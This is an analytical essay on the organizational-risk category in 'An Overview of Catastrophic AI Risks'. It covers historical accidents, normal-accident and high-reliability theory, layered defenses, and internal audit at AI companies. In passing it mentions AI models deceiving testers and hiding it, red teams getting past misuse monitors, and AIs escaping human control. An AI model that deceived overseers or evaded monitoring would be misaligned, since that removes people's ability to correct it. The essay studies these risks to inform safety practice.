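# Organizational risk and safety culture in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

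## What are organizational risks, and why does the paper treat them as a separate danger?

Organizational risk, in the study of AI safety, is the risk that an AI developer's own errors, procedures, structure or culture lead to a catastrophic accident, or to the leak or theft of a dangerous system. Nobody has to intend the harm, and the AI system does not have to turn against its makers. The category comes from a survey by three researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, sorted the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe into four groups:

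- Malicious use: people deliberately use AI to do harm on a large scale, for example by making a biological weapon.
- AI race: competition pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems, or to hand control over to them, although this is in no one's interest.
- Organizational risks: accidents arise from the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them.
- Rogue AIs: people lose control of systems more intelligent than they are.

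"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" links each group of risks to a kind of cause. Malicious use is intentional, the AI race is environmental or structural, organizational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are a problem internal to the technology. The paper is written for a wide audience, with invented stories and a simplified style, so its historical examples are brief. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (CRC Press), reprints the argument about organizations nearly word for word, omits the accompanying list of recommendations, and adds a long chapter on safety engineering.

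### The argument

The case for treating organizations as a danger of their own runs in four steps.

1. Serious accidents happen even when nobody means harm and no rival is pressing. The authors' examples are the Challenger space shuttle, the Chernobyl reactor, a partial meltdown at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island, and a leak of anthrax from a laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk.
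2. Engineers understand AI far less well than nuclear reactors or rockets, and AI developers work to much looser standards.
3. An accident with AI could be catastrophic and hard to reverse, because anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can copy and run it.
4. So the way a developer is run matters to safety, alongside the technical work of alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.

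Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with older technologies such as nuclear reactors. Reactor designers work from solid theory and stress-test their components to the extreme, and reactors still have accidents. AI developers, by contrast, often cannot explain why a design choice worked, even after the fact. New abilities can appear during training without warning, and flaws can stay hidden for years. The paper's example is KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any ordinary human player, in which researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently.

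In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) criticize much writing on AI safety, including an earlier paper by Hendrycks and others, for assuming that traditional concepts of safety will not work for AI. In their view, an AI system looks much less novel once one examines the people, incentives and review processes around the model. But the two sides are closer than this criticism suggests, since the 2023 overview borrows heavily from the study of older industries. The textbook also warns against the opposite mistake of expecting a safety strategy for rockets or power plants to fit AI. The comparison with older industries supports the fairly modest conclusion that organizations have failed badly with technologies they understood better than anyone understands AI. It does not show what an AI accident would look like.

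"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" describes one real AI accident. Researchers at OpenAI were training a system to write helpful, uplifting text, using a score called a reward that training tries to increase. During a code cleanup, someone accidentally flipped the reward's sign, so training pushed the system toward whatever scored worst. Overnight, the system began producing hate-filled and sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped it.

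The mistake was tiny, and an ordinary safeguard was missing because no person or program was in place to halt the run. The harm, a night of obscene text, was also tiny. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" has to assume a far more dangerous system to get from there to a catastrophe. It suggests several routes, including a bug in a deployed product, the unintended release of a weaponized model, and a leak or hack. In most of these, the final damage belongs to one of the paper's other risk categories. A leaked model, for example, is a disaster because a terrorist uses it or because it escapes human control. Organizational failures often allow those harms to happen, so the category is important but hard to count separately.

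Another risk comes from research that creates danger on purpose. In virology, "gain-of-function" research gives a virus new abilities, sometimes more dangerous ones, in order to study them. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the term to training an AI system to be harmful in order to learn its limits and assess the risks. They grant that such work can be useful, but they worry that with more advanced systems, researchers may uncover capabilities much worse than they expected. They think the work may be prudent only under strict safety procedures, with oversight and a commitment to sharing the results responsibly.

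### Safety culture and its neighbors

The argument about how developers should behave relies mainly on three terms, the broadest of which is safety culture. According to the 2023 overview, members of an organization with a strong safety culture have internalized the rules and see safety as a key objective of their work rather than a constraint. Leaders are committed to safety, individuals take personal responsibility for it, and people can discuss problems without fear of retribution. The textbook defines safety culture more briefly as how seriously the people in an organization take safety and how that translates into their actions. By that definition, a company that constantly talks about safety but changes nothing has a weak safety culture.

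A questioning attitude is the habit of continually challenging current conditions and activities to find discrepancies that might lead to an error. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" suggests that such an attitude during the fatal test at Chernobyl might have prevented the explosion.

A security mindset, a term from computer security, goes further. It means asking how an attacker could make the system fail and considering the worst case as well as the average one. People with this mindset do not call a system safe just because a short brainstorming session turned up no hazards. They also take apparently harmless errors seriously, since a clever adversary might exploit one, or several might occur together. In the OpenAI case, a questioning colleague might have asked why no one was watching the training run, while a security-minded one would have assumed that the reward could be wrong and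 built in an automatic stop.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) repeats a story from Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, to show that safety culture can be poor even where the stakes are highest. Blair said that before 1977 the US Air Force had set the codes that unlocked its intercontinental missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denies this. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used" to enable a Minuteman missile. Both the overview and the textbook leave out the denial.

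Blair (2015) replied by quoting the Air Force's own documents. In a technical manual in force from June 1973, the code switches are normally set to 00000000, and the launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. An official history of Strategic Air Command for 1977 describes a program to remove the enabling code from the launch control centers, so that crews would have to receive it with their orders. We have these documents only through Blair's quotations, but they are specific, and the denial as reported offers no comparable evidence. Blair is very probably right. The zeros amounted to having no password, because the crew only had to check the setting and turn a switch.

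Blair's reply also contains what may be a better example of weak safety culture. Crews had long slept on duty, breaking a rule that two qualified people must watch each other near nuclear weapons, and the Air Force ignored it. The real locks arrived only when commanders wanted to save money with a smaller force, which meant officially letting one crew member nap, and they needed a technical safeguard to compensate.

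### Was competition really absent?

The distinction between organizational risks and the AI race depends on the claim that accidents happen even without rivalry, which the four historical cases have to support. Challenger is the best documented. The shuttle broke apart about 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing everyone on board, because a joint in one of its booster rockets failed to contain burning gas. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by then, and they write of an "absence of competitive pressure". A model answer in the AI Safety Book's *Organizational Risks*, a study page that accompanies the textbook, more bluntly attributes the disaster to organizational negligence, "not competition".

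The official inquiries give a different account. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, or Rogers Commission, devoted a chapter of its 1986 report to "pressures on the system". NASA had strained to fly nine missions in 1985, had scheduled 15 for 1986, and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. Its commitments to paying customers with satellites to launch required it to fly a certain number of missions on time. Budget cuts also took away $83.3 million of the $285.3 million NASA needed for spare parts and other logistics, and technicians had to take 45 of the roughly 300 parts Challenger required from other orbiters. Some contract staff worked 72 hours a week or more.

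The pace also meant that NASA managers held the formal readiness review for Challenger while the previous shuttle mission was still in orbit, before engineers could inspect its boosters. The engineers later found erosion in the O-rings, the rubber seals in the same kind of joint that would fail on Challenger.

The House Committee on Science and Technology went further in its *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), concluding that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". It found that engineers had recognized the problem with the joint early enough to redesign it, but that NASA put schedule and cost first. The committee accepted that Congress and the administration shared the blame because they had led NASA to expect "internationally competitive flight costs". It also described pressure inside the agency to become a "quasicompetitive business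 operation".

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" is right about the superpower race but wrong to infer that competitive pressure was missing. Rivalry, the fear that someone else will get there first or take the customers, differs from pressure to produce, which is the need to meet targets with the staff and money available. A monopoly or a government ministry can face pressure to produce too. NASA plainly did, along with some commercial rivalry, and the pressure worked slowly through targets and budgets. As for the launch decision itself, the Rogers Commission questioned everyone who had played a key role and found no outside intervention.

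The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who began to investigate the disaster in 1986, concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct". Vaughan thought the official report implied that managers had knowingly risked lives to keep to the schedule, but she came to reject that explanation. The book's best-known idea is the normalization of deviance, which Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* defines as the process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organization.

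The shuttle's O-ring seals did not behave as they should, so engineers added a heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely and the repairs seemed to work, so NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk and each safe return as further evidence that it was. When engineers warned about low temperatures before the last launch, they did not have enough data to overturn a judgment that past flights appeared to confirm. At least some of them had the questioning attitude that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, but it did not stop the launch because the organization expected them to prove that the launch was unsafe.

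Much of Vaughan's explanation is about something other than haste, which gives the organizational category content of its own. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on a US government site about patient safety, identifies two causes besides the timetable: knowledge was held in separate, secretive parts of NASA, and people minimized or explained away unwelcome test results. The Rogers Commission found another. No one thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, at which NASA and the booster's manufacturer discussed the problem. NASA could have changed that without moving any launch dates. Still, Columbia Magazine lists production pressures among the causes of normalization, along with poor communication and workplace culture. Kroll and colleagues similarly say that the hazards behind Challenger, Chernobyl and other disasters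 were well known beforehand, and that organizations failed to act on them for social, political and economic reasons.

The two Soviet cases are weaker evidence that accidents can happen without much competitive pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a poorly prepared night shift at Chernobyl mishandled a safety test in April 1986, and that a procedural failure and poor maintenance at Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores in April 1979, causing at least 66 confirmed deaths. They infer low competitive pressure in both cases mainly from state control. But NASA was a state agency too, and it still faced unrealistic targets. Sverdlovsk is also an odd choice because it was a military laboratory during the Cold War. Rivalry may well explain why the anthrax was there, even if it had nothing to do with the condition of the safety equipment. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that Three Mile Island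 had few outside influences.

### Does the category survive?

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) also connects organizational risks to competition. It later describes how a corporate race could lead a company to save on information security, so that one of its models leaks to someone with bad intentions. In the textbook, Hendrycks lists competitive pressure alongside safety culture among the systemic factors that shape an organization's safety, and says that it can compel people to cut corners. In the short story that illustrates weak safety culture, an AI company's chief risk officer objects to training a more powerful model, and one executive answers that competitors have done much less. When the officer objects again after a near miss, the chief executive shows the normalization of deviance by replying that it turned out fine last time.

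Organizational risks still form a separate category, because the four groups sort catastrophes by their nearest cause, and a more distant cause can contribute to several groups. For example, an accident that a race made more likely still counts as an accident. The remedies also differ, since regulation and international agreements can ease a race, but only changes inside a company will put a safety engineer in the meeting or stop a faulty training run overnight.

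The textbook gives a better basis for the distinction than the historical cases do, because it lists safety costs as a factor separate from competition. Work on making AI systems easier to interpret takes staff and computing power that could have gone into more capable models, and it may delay the product. Even a developer with no rivals would face those costs and so have a reason to skimp on safety.

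The evidence cannot show how much risk would remain if the race stopped. The authors chose four accidents, and commercial pressure contributed to at least one of them, Challenger. Estimating the remaining risk would require comparing organizations that handle similar hazards under strong and weak competition, including those that had no disaster, and the 2023 overview does not attempt this. AI companies do compete, so their safety cultures have to hold up under pressure from rivals as well as the ordinary pressure to ship.

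## Does research on accidents show that good organization prevents catastrophe?

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) claims that accidents in complex systems are inevitable, but also that organizations with a strong safety culture can avoid catastrophes. These claims are in tension, and each comes from a different school of researchers. The two schools have argued since the 1980s about whether careful management can make a hazardous technology safe. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside combine the claims by arguing that developers will not prevent every accident but can keep an accident from becoming a catastrophe.

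### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the pessimistic view after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. He argued that interactive complexity and tight coupling together make serious accidents inevitable, or "normal", however well people manage the system. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes both features. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly changes others. When a system has both features, an unexpected problem spreads before anyone can work out what is happening.

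"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" illustrates complexity with a yellow maintenance tag at Three Mile Island. Tags on the control panel there marked equipment that was out of service. Neither the tag nor the indicator light it covered was faulty, but because the tag hid the light, the operators did not notice that a valve in the emergency feedwater lines was closed.

Events then moved too fast for the operators. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Instruments showed the pressure and temperature of the cooling water, but nothing showed directly that it was turning into steam. The operators shut off the emergency cooling. If they had left it on, the accident would have been fairly minor.

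The same inquiry also gives strong evidence for the opposing school. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at the company that supplied the reactor's steam system had warned that operators elsewhere had made the same mistake with the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but it sent none. The commission's conclusion that an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable" resembles Perrow's view, but it was based on fixable problems: poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and lessons that never reached the operators.

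Perrow concluded that society should not build complex, tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be extremely serious, because safety devices add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept this example but reject Perrow's conclusion because they say the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, or adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its coupling. They can limit the harm from an accident without foreseeing every possible cause, as they do when they equip a ship with lifeboats.

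Hendrycks lists eight principles of safe design in the textbook, and several follow this advice. Separation of duties keeps any one person or AI agent from controlling a whole system. Under the principle of least privilege, each gets only the access its task requires, so a company would not give an AI agent administrator rights just to sort documents. A fail-safe leaves a system harmless when it breaks. For example, an elevator's brakes clamp onto the rails if the cable goes slack, and an AI system could similarly stop acting when its confidence in a decision drops below a set level. Negative feedback would counter any growth in an AI's power, for example by disconnecting it from the internet. Transparency means operators know enough about a system to handle it safely.

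The remaining principles are redundancy, defense in depth (several different safeguards) and antifragility, the ability to grow stronger after failures. Antifragility can backfire, as it did with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours.

AI systems clearly meet Perrow's condition of complexity. How tightly coupled they are depends more on developers' choices. Developers can usually pause a training run to investigate a problem, but a company that updates a model for all its users at once exposes all of them to any new fault at the same time. Hendrycks suggests releasing models to gradually larger groups and increasing the computing power used in training in smaller steps, for example by a factor of three instead of ten. Both measures give developers more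 time to notice a problem.

### High-reliability organizations

The more optimistic school began with researchers including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, who in the 1980s and 1990s studied organizations that ran dangerous operations with very few serious errors. They called these high-reliability organizations, or HROs. Their best-known cases are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants.

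Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied this research to AI in *Robust human organizations* (AIhub, 2019). He came to it through a military disaster in which the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with an automated defense system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone on board. The US Navy responded by overhauling its training of Aegis crews and adopting many HRO practices. Dietterich describes five such practices, from a 1999 paper by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. The applications to an AI company below are illustrations.

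1. Preoccupation with failure. HROs study every mistake and near miss, and they take a lack of reports as a sign that people are not looking hard enough. An AI company would investigate odd behavior in testing even when it did no harm, and a long run of clean safety tests would make it suspect the tests.
2. Reluctance to simplify. HROs hire people with varied backgrounds and have them challenge one another's explanations. If a model deceived a tester, the company would not settle for "bad training data" until security staff, interpretability researchers and outsiders had looked for other causes.
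3. Sensitivity to operations. A small group always knows what the system is doing and checks whether known inputs explain it. In the OpenAI accident with the reversed reward, such a group would have been watching the training run overnight.
4. Commitment to resilience. Teams practice improvising in response to surprises. An AI company might stage the theft of a model without warning its staff, and see how quickly the right people found each other.
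5. Under-specification of structures. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and news of a problem spreads widely instead of following a fixed reporting line. A junior engineer could stop a training run or hold up a launch.

Dietterich also argued, more strictly, that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. Police in South Wales had used face recognition at 15 public events, where it correctly flagged 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alerts were wrong. Police could still use such a tool safely if they had time to check every alert, but an officer with a body camera facing someone who may be armed does not. By this standard, some uses are unsafe even with a good model and a well-run organization.

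### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

Dulac and colleagues object to the definition of a high reliability organization (HRO). Roberts proposed calling an organization highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. A dangerous plant could fail at almost any second, so nearly every organization that is still open would pass. Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for a given activity over the same length of time. On that measure, aircraft carrier landings, a favorite example in HRO research, have a relatively high accident rate.

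They also argue that the organizations in these studies fall outside Perrow's theory because they do not meet its conditions. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their planes. These systems are loosely coupled, which suggests that good design deserves some of the credit the HRO researchers gave to culture.

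The most damaging objection for AI is that HROs depend on knowing their technology thoroughly. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that people in HROs "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". NASA never knew the space shuttle that well, and AI developers understand their systems even less. The shuttle had just over 4,000 components in the most critical category, and at any time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers allowing flights despite unresolved problems.

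HROs also rarely have to choose between safety and their mission. In peacetime, a carrier's crew has little to do except launch and land aircraft safely, and it can call off flights in bad weather without losing much. In war, the crew has to weigh safety against speed and strategy, and Dulac and colleagues cite the Vincennes as a sign that reliability suffers in combat. An AI company that sells models under pressure from rivals looks more like the carrier at war.

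The overview acknowledges some of this, saying that HRO practices are no panacea and that AI developers will have to go beyond them. In the textbook, Hendrycks also concedes that the near-complete knowledge HROs have may be rare, that other organizations may not put safety first, and that several HROs may be loosely coupled. Hendrycks adds that local experts may not know enough about the whole system to make good decisions, and regards the dispute between the two schools as unsettled.

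These concessions do not discredit all five practices. Dulac and colleagues say that other organizations can and should copy much of the safety culture on aircraft carriers. Their account shows that the power to stop an operation is easier to copy than the power to start one. The lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing but cannot order one, and stopping usually takes much less knowledge of the whole system than acting does, which suits a company that does not fully understand its product. Looking hard for small failures also matters more when people cannot predict from theory where the large ones will come from.

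Software offers a partial counterexample to the claim that high reliability requires a stable, well-understood technology. Kroll and colleagues point to site reliability engineering, which large internet companies use to keep constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance on an "error budget", a limit on failures such as downtime, and delay new features when a service exceeds it. Executives can usually overrule the delay, but they have to give something up to do so, and a review follows. The method works partly because outages hurt the company that causes them, and because outages are frequent enough to learn from. Neither condition holds for a catastrophe whose victims are mostly outsiders. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, pressure for safety has to come from outside the firm, for example from regulators.

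### Accidents without a broken part

Dulac and colleagues say that both schools think of accidents as chains of failures, but some accidents involve no failure at all. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 because its legs produced a false signal as they unfolded. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as designed, and shut off the engines too early. More reliable legs or software would not have helped. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws the same lesson for AI from Leveson's work: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety."

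The textbook therefore adds three models that treat safety as a property of the whole system. Jens Rasmussen's model traces responsibility for an accident through six levels: government, regulators, the company, its managers, frontline workers, and the work itself. Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as a control problem in which each level must keep the one below it out of dangerous states. Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure" model describes how many small decisions, each reasonable at the time, can gradually use up a system's margin of safety.

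Dobbe says a controller in such a system, whether a person or a machine, needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. By this test, OpenAI's staff had the power to act on the reversed reward, but they were not observing the process and lacked an accurate model of it.

Drift may also explain how both older theories can be right. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes a proposal by Shrivastava and others that each theory fits a different stage of an organization's life. At first, a well-run organization follows its procedures, as HRO theory describes. Its staff slowly find quicker ways of working, and teams stop coordinating closely. Nothing goes wrong until an emergency suddenly requires the teams to act together again and they no longer can, which is the stage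 Perrow's theory describes.

The reconciliation is plausible, but it makes HRO theory hard to test. If every serious accident shows that an organization had already stopped being highly reliable, no accident can count against the theory. For an AI developer, the useful part is the warning that a good safety record can itself cause the drift.

### Layers of defense and what they share

The overview's main design principle is the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The safeguards it lists for AI include safety culture, red teaming (asking people to attack a system to find its faults), anomaly detection, information security and transparency. Hendrycks suggests that in many cases adding a safeguard removes about 90% of the remaining risk.

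Suppose a company has four layers of defense, each of which misses 10% of dangerous faults. If the layers fail independently, the share of faults that gets past all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If a single cause, such as a rushed launch, also disables all four layers 1% of the time, the share rises to 0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0001), or about 1 in 100. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured these rates for an AI company.

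| Layers, each missing 10% | Time when a shared cause disables them all | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Never | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5 | Never | 1 in 100,000 |
| 4 | 1% | About 1 in 100 |
| 5 | 1% | About 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 0.5% | About 1 in 200 |

When the layers share a weakness, adding a fifth barely reduces the risk, while halving the shared weakness nearly halves it. Such weaknesses are common in other industries. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner flying out of Miami that had more engines than it needed but lost oil pressure in all three, because mechanics had left the same small seals off each one.

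A poor safety culture is likely to weaken all the layers together, because red teamers soften their reports and engineers ignore alerts. It is therefore odd to draw culture as one slice among several. If culture were only one of the four layers, losing it would raise the share of missed faults from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If a poor culture instead made every layer miss 30% of faults rather than 10%, about 1 in 120 would get through.

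Kroll and colleagues support this second view. They warn against treating culture as something an organization can install, like an operating system. They argue that culture determines which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. An override's success depends on whether the organization has already decided to accept a short-term loss. So a company could have an admirable culture and still release a dangerous model because nobody with safety concerns had the authority to stop it.

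They also fault the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. Hendrycks partly agrees. The textbook uses the model to add up layers of protection, but a few pages later it reports that safety engineers largely consider such models simplistic and outdated. The model is still a good reminder not to rely on one safeguard, but the number of safeguards alone should not reassure anyone.

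Kroll and colleagues reject the debate about existential risk from hypothetical future AI because they think it distracts from harm in real systems. Their examples include a healthcare algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending as a measure of illness. They still put a lot of weight on organization, which strengthens this part of the overview's case by showing that it does not depend on expecting a catastrophe.

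### Do safety programs reduce harm?

Studies of programs to change organizations offer better evidence than case studies of disasters, and researchers have done many such studies in hospitals. In 2013, Sallie Weaver and colleagues published a systematic review in the Annals of Internal Medicine of efforts to improve safety culture in hospitals. It covered research from January 2000 to October 2012 and included 33 studies. Twenty tested team training or efforts to improve communication, and others tested ward rounds by executives or a combination of measures in one unit.

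Twenty-nine of the 33 studies reported some improvement in safety culture or in results for patients, but the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low. Most studies compared a hospital before and after the program, so something else could have caused the change. The studies also measured such different outcomes that their results were hard to combine, and a better score on a staff survey does not prove that fewer patients came to harm. The review modestly supports the idea that deliberate effort can improve an organization's safety, at least against frequent harms in a well-understood field.

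The US Navy's submarine record is more dramatic evidence, but less controlled. Kroll and colleagues count one submarine lost after the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a program to assure the quality of work on submarine hulls. The Navy had shortened the overhaul of that submarine, the USS Scorpion, and left out safety-critical work to get it back into service during the Cold War. The loss fits the view that strict procedures work until someone waives them, but a single case cannot prove it.

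Direct evidence on whether good organization prevents catastrophes may never arrive in time. If one AI company were likely to cause a disaster once in 100 years and another once in 1,000, the more dangerous company would still have about an 82% chance of avoiding one for 20 years, compared with 98% for the safer company. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence of which company was safer. Near misses are more common, but researchers interpret them in opposite ways. Hendrycks notes that the near misses at some HROs could mean that these organizations were lucky or that their safeguards worked.

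## What does the paper ask AI developers to do, and how would each practice work?

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" ends its discussion of organizations with a list of practices for AI developers. Section 1.4 of the textbook omits the list but keeps "Weak Safety Culture", the story of the overruled chief risk officer. The story is a useful test of the list because the company in it already has two of the recommended practices, and disaster still follows.

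### The story

An AI company is deciding whether to train a new model. Its chief risk officer (CRO), the senior executive responsible for managing risk, points out that the previous model was worryingly good at hacking. The CRO thinks the safeguards against misuse are promising but too weak for a much more capable model. The other executives disagree, and one expects research to improve the safeguards before the release. The CRO, whom the company hired only to satisfy a regulation, gives in and approves the training.

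A few months after the release, a fairly inexperienced hacker uses the model to attack a large bank. The attack fails but gets further than any before it. The company blocks that kind of help but makes no deeper changes. When it plans an even larger model, the CRO asks for a delay and the chief executive refuses. The CRO resigns but says nothing in public, because all employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. A more agreeable successor approves the plan. A month after the new model's release, terrorists use it to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems.

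The executives had plenty of warning, since the CRO objected twice and the attack on the bank confirmed the first objection. Practices that only produce more information would therefore have helped less than practices that change who decides or what happens when people disagree.

### Before training and release

A company commissions an external red team to attack a model before deciding whether to release it. The team might provoke dangerous behavior or find a way past the system that monitors for forbidden uses. Hendrycks and colleagues add that red teams can give indirect warnings. If a team finds that small models deceive people, for example, larger ones may do the same and hide it better. In the story, the CRO could cite only a limited evaluation. A red team could have shown the model breaking into a test network. That evidence would have been harder to dismiss, but the executives could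 still have gone ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider red teaming inadequate by itself because outsiders cannot find every problem the company might. It also comes too late for some hazards, since a red team needs a model to attack and training itself may be dangerous. They therefore want companies to be required to provide positive evidence of safety before they start training and again before deployment. The evidence would include well-founded predictions of the new system's abilities, plans for monitoring and security, and a demonstration that the company's procedures for later decisions are sound.

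This reverses the burden of proof. With red teaming alone, a company releases a model unless someone finds a serious fault, but under the stricter rule it must make a case for safety before it even trains the model. That rule would have changed the first meeting in the story more than any other practice, because the executive who expected better safeguards by the release date offered no evidence for them.

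The proposal leaves out who would judge the evidence. If the executives presenting it also judged it, they would probably already be convinced by their own argument. The required predictions would also be hard to make if, as the overview warns, new abilities can appear during training without notice. A developer could partly solve this by predicting a range of abilities and agreeing in advance to stop training if the model exceeds it.

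Staged release, or widening access to a model step by step, should reveal failures that testers missed while few people can be harmed. It works less well against attackers who can wait for the full release. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that companies delay training or deploying more powerful systems until the current ones have proved safe over time. In the story, that rule might have stopped the second model after the attack on the bank. But the executives treated the failed attack as proof that their safeguards worked, so for the rule to work, the company would have needed to define beforehand what counted as a safety failure.

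In a publication review, an internal board considers whether others could use a company's research to do harm, and whether to publish it. For the most powerful models, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies keep the weights private and offer controlled access instead. This should prevent a harmful release that nobody can reverse. It would not have helped in the story, where the terrorists used the company's own product.

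### Inside the company

Hendrycks and colleagues want a chief risk officer to assess and reduce the risks of powerful AI systems, and to review decisions to train a model or expand its use. They also want companies to specify who is ultimately responsible for each decision. These measures should restrain a reckless chief executive and make it harder for executives to disown a bad decision.

The company in the story has a CRO who reviews its plans but cannot stop them, so the review achieves nothing. The CRO's signature may even do harm by letting the other executives share the blame. The overview recommends careful review but does not say that a CRO should have a veto. A company could fill this gap by suspending any decision the CRO objects to until the board has heard both sides. It could also require the board's consent to replace the CRO, which would make it harder to install someone more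 agreeable.

The overview offers little evidence for these roles. To support the claim that a CRO can reduce risk, it cites a study of how appointing one affects a firm's own risk and efficiency. Those effects may have little to do with the danger the firm poses to the public. For internal audit, it cites a university's web page about the job.

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a much fuller case for internal audit in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023). The paper is about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. An internal audit team continually checks whether a company's risk management works. It reports directly to the board, and senior managers cannot interfere with its work.

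The board needs such a team because many of its members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A head of research whose career would benefit from a launch may play down the risks. The CRO tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how reliable the CRO's account is. In a common scheme called the three lines of defense, the research and product teams manage the risks of their own work, risk managers supervise them, and internal auditors check the risk managers.

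Schuett suggests starting with a head of audit and two full-time staff. They might recalculate a risk estimate, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule and see whether anyone notices. They could also hear from whistleblowers in confidence. In the story, an audit team would have given the board an account of the attack on the bank that didn't come from the chief executive, and the CRO could have taken the complaint to the team without criticizing the company in public. None of the practices on the overview's list would have removed the non-disparagement agreement or protected a CRO who broke it.

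Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. Auditors cost money, annoy busy people, and may delay a release by weeks or months if they find a flawed risk assessment. They also need the skill to spot bad practices and the courage to report them. Studies in other industries link internal audit to better financial results and fraud prevention, but Schuett hopes for different benefits at AI companies. The board must also be willing to act on an audit report, and the directors in the story would not have done so if they shared the chief executive's optimism.

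Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work through the practical choices. They want to help companies meet a commitment in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which someone must take responsibility for telling the board whether the company's risk management is adequate. They describe three levels at which auditors could work:

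- The model: whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves, and whether its filters stop harmful output. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists and the findings go out of date quickly.
- The systems around the model: whether the company protects the weights, notices misuse and responds to incidents. Ordinary computer security auditors can do much of this work, but it does not reveal how dangerous the model is.
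- Governance: who makes decisions, what they know, and who can overrule them. These audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest, but they can miss what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, yet it failed to fix known weaknesses.

The auditors' access matters as much as the level. Auditors can use interviews and incident records to check whether a safeguard works as the written policies say it should. An auditor who saw only the paperwork of the company in the story would find a CRO's signature on every plan, and would need interviews to learn that the other executives had worn the CRO down. Access to weights and technical logs allows deeper checks but creates another opportunity for theft, so Gomez and colleagues suggest measures such as time limits and secure rooms.

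Gomez and colleagues favor an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. This keeps the most sensitive material inside the company while adding expertise and some independence. Companies normally audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, so a finding could be three releases old before anyone repeats the audit. They therefore suggest extra audits after serious incidents, quick six-to-eight-week reviews, and continuous automated checks. Their ratings of each option's cost and disruption are judgments drawn largely from other industries.

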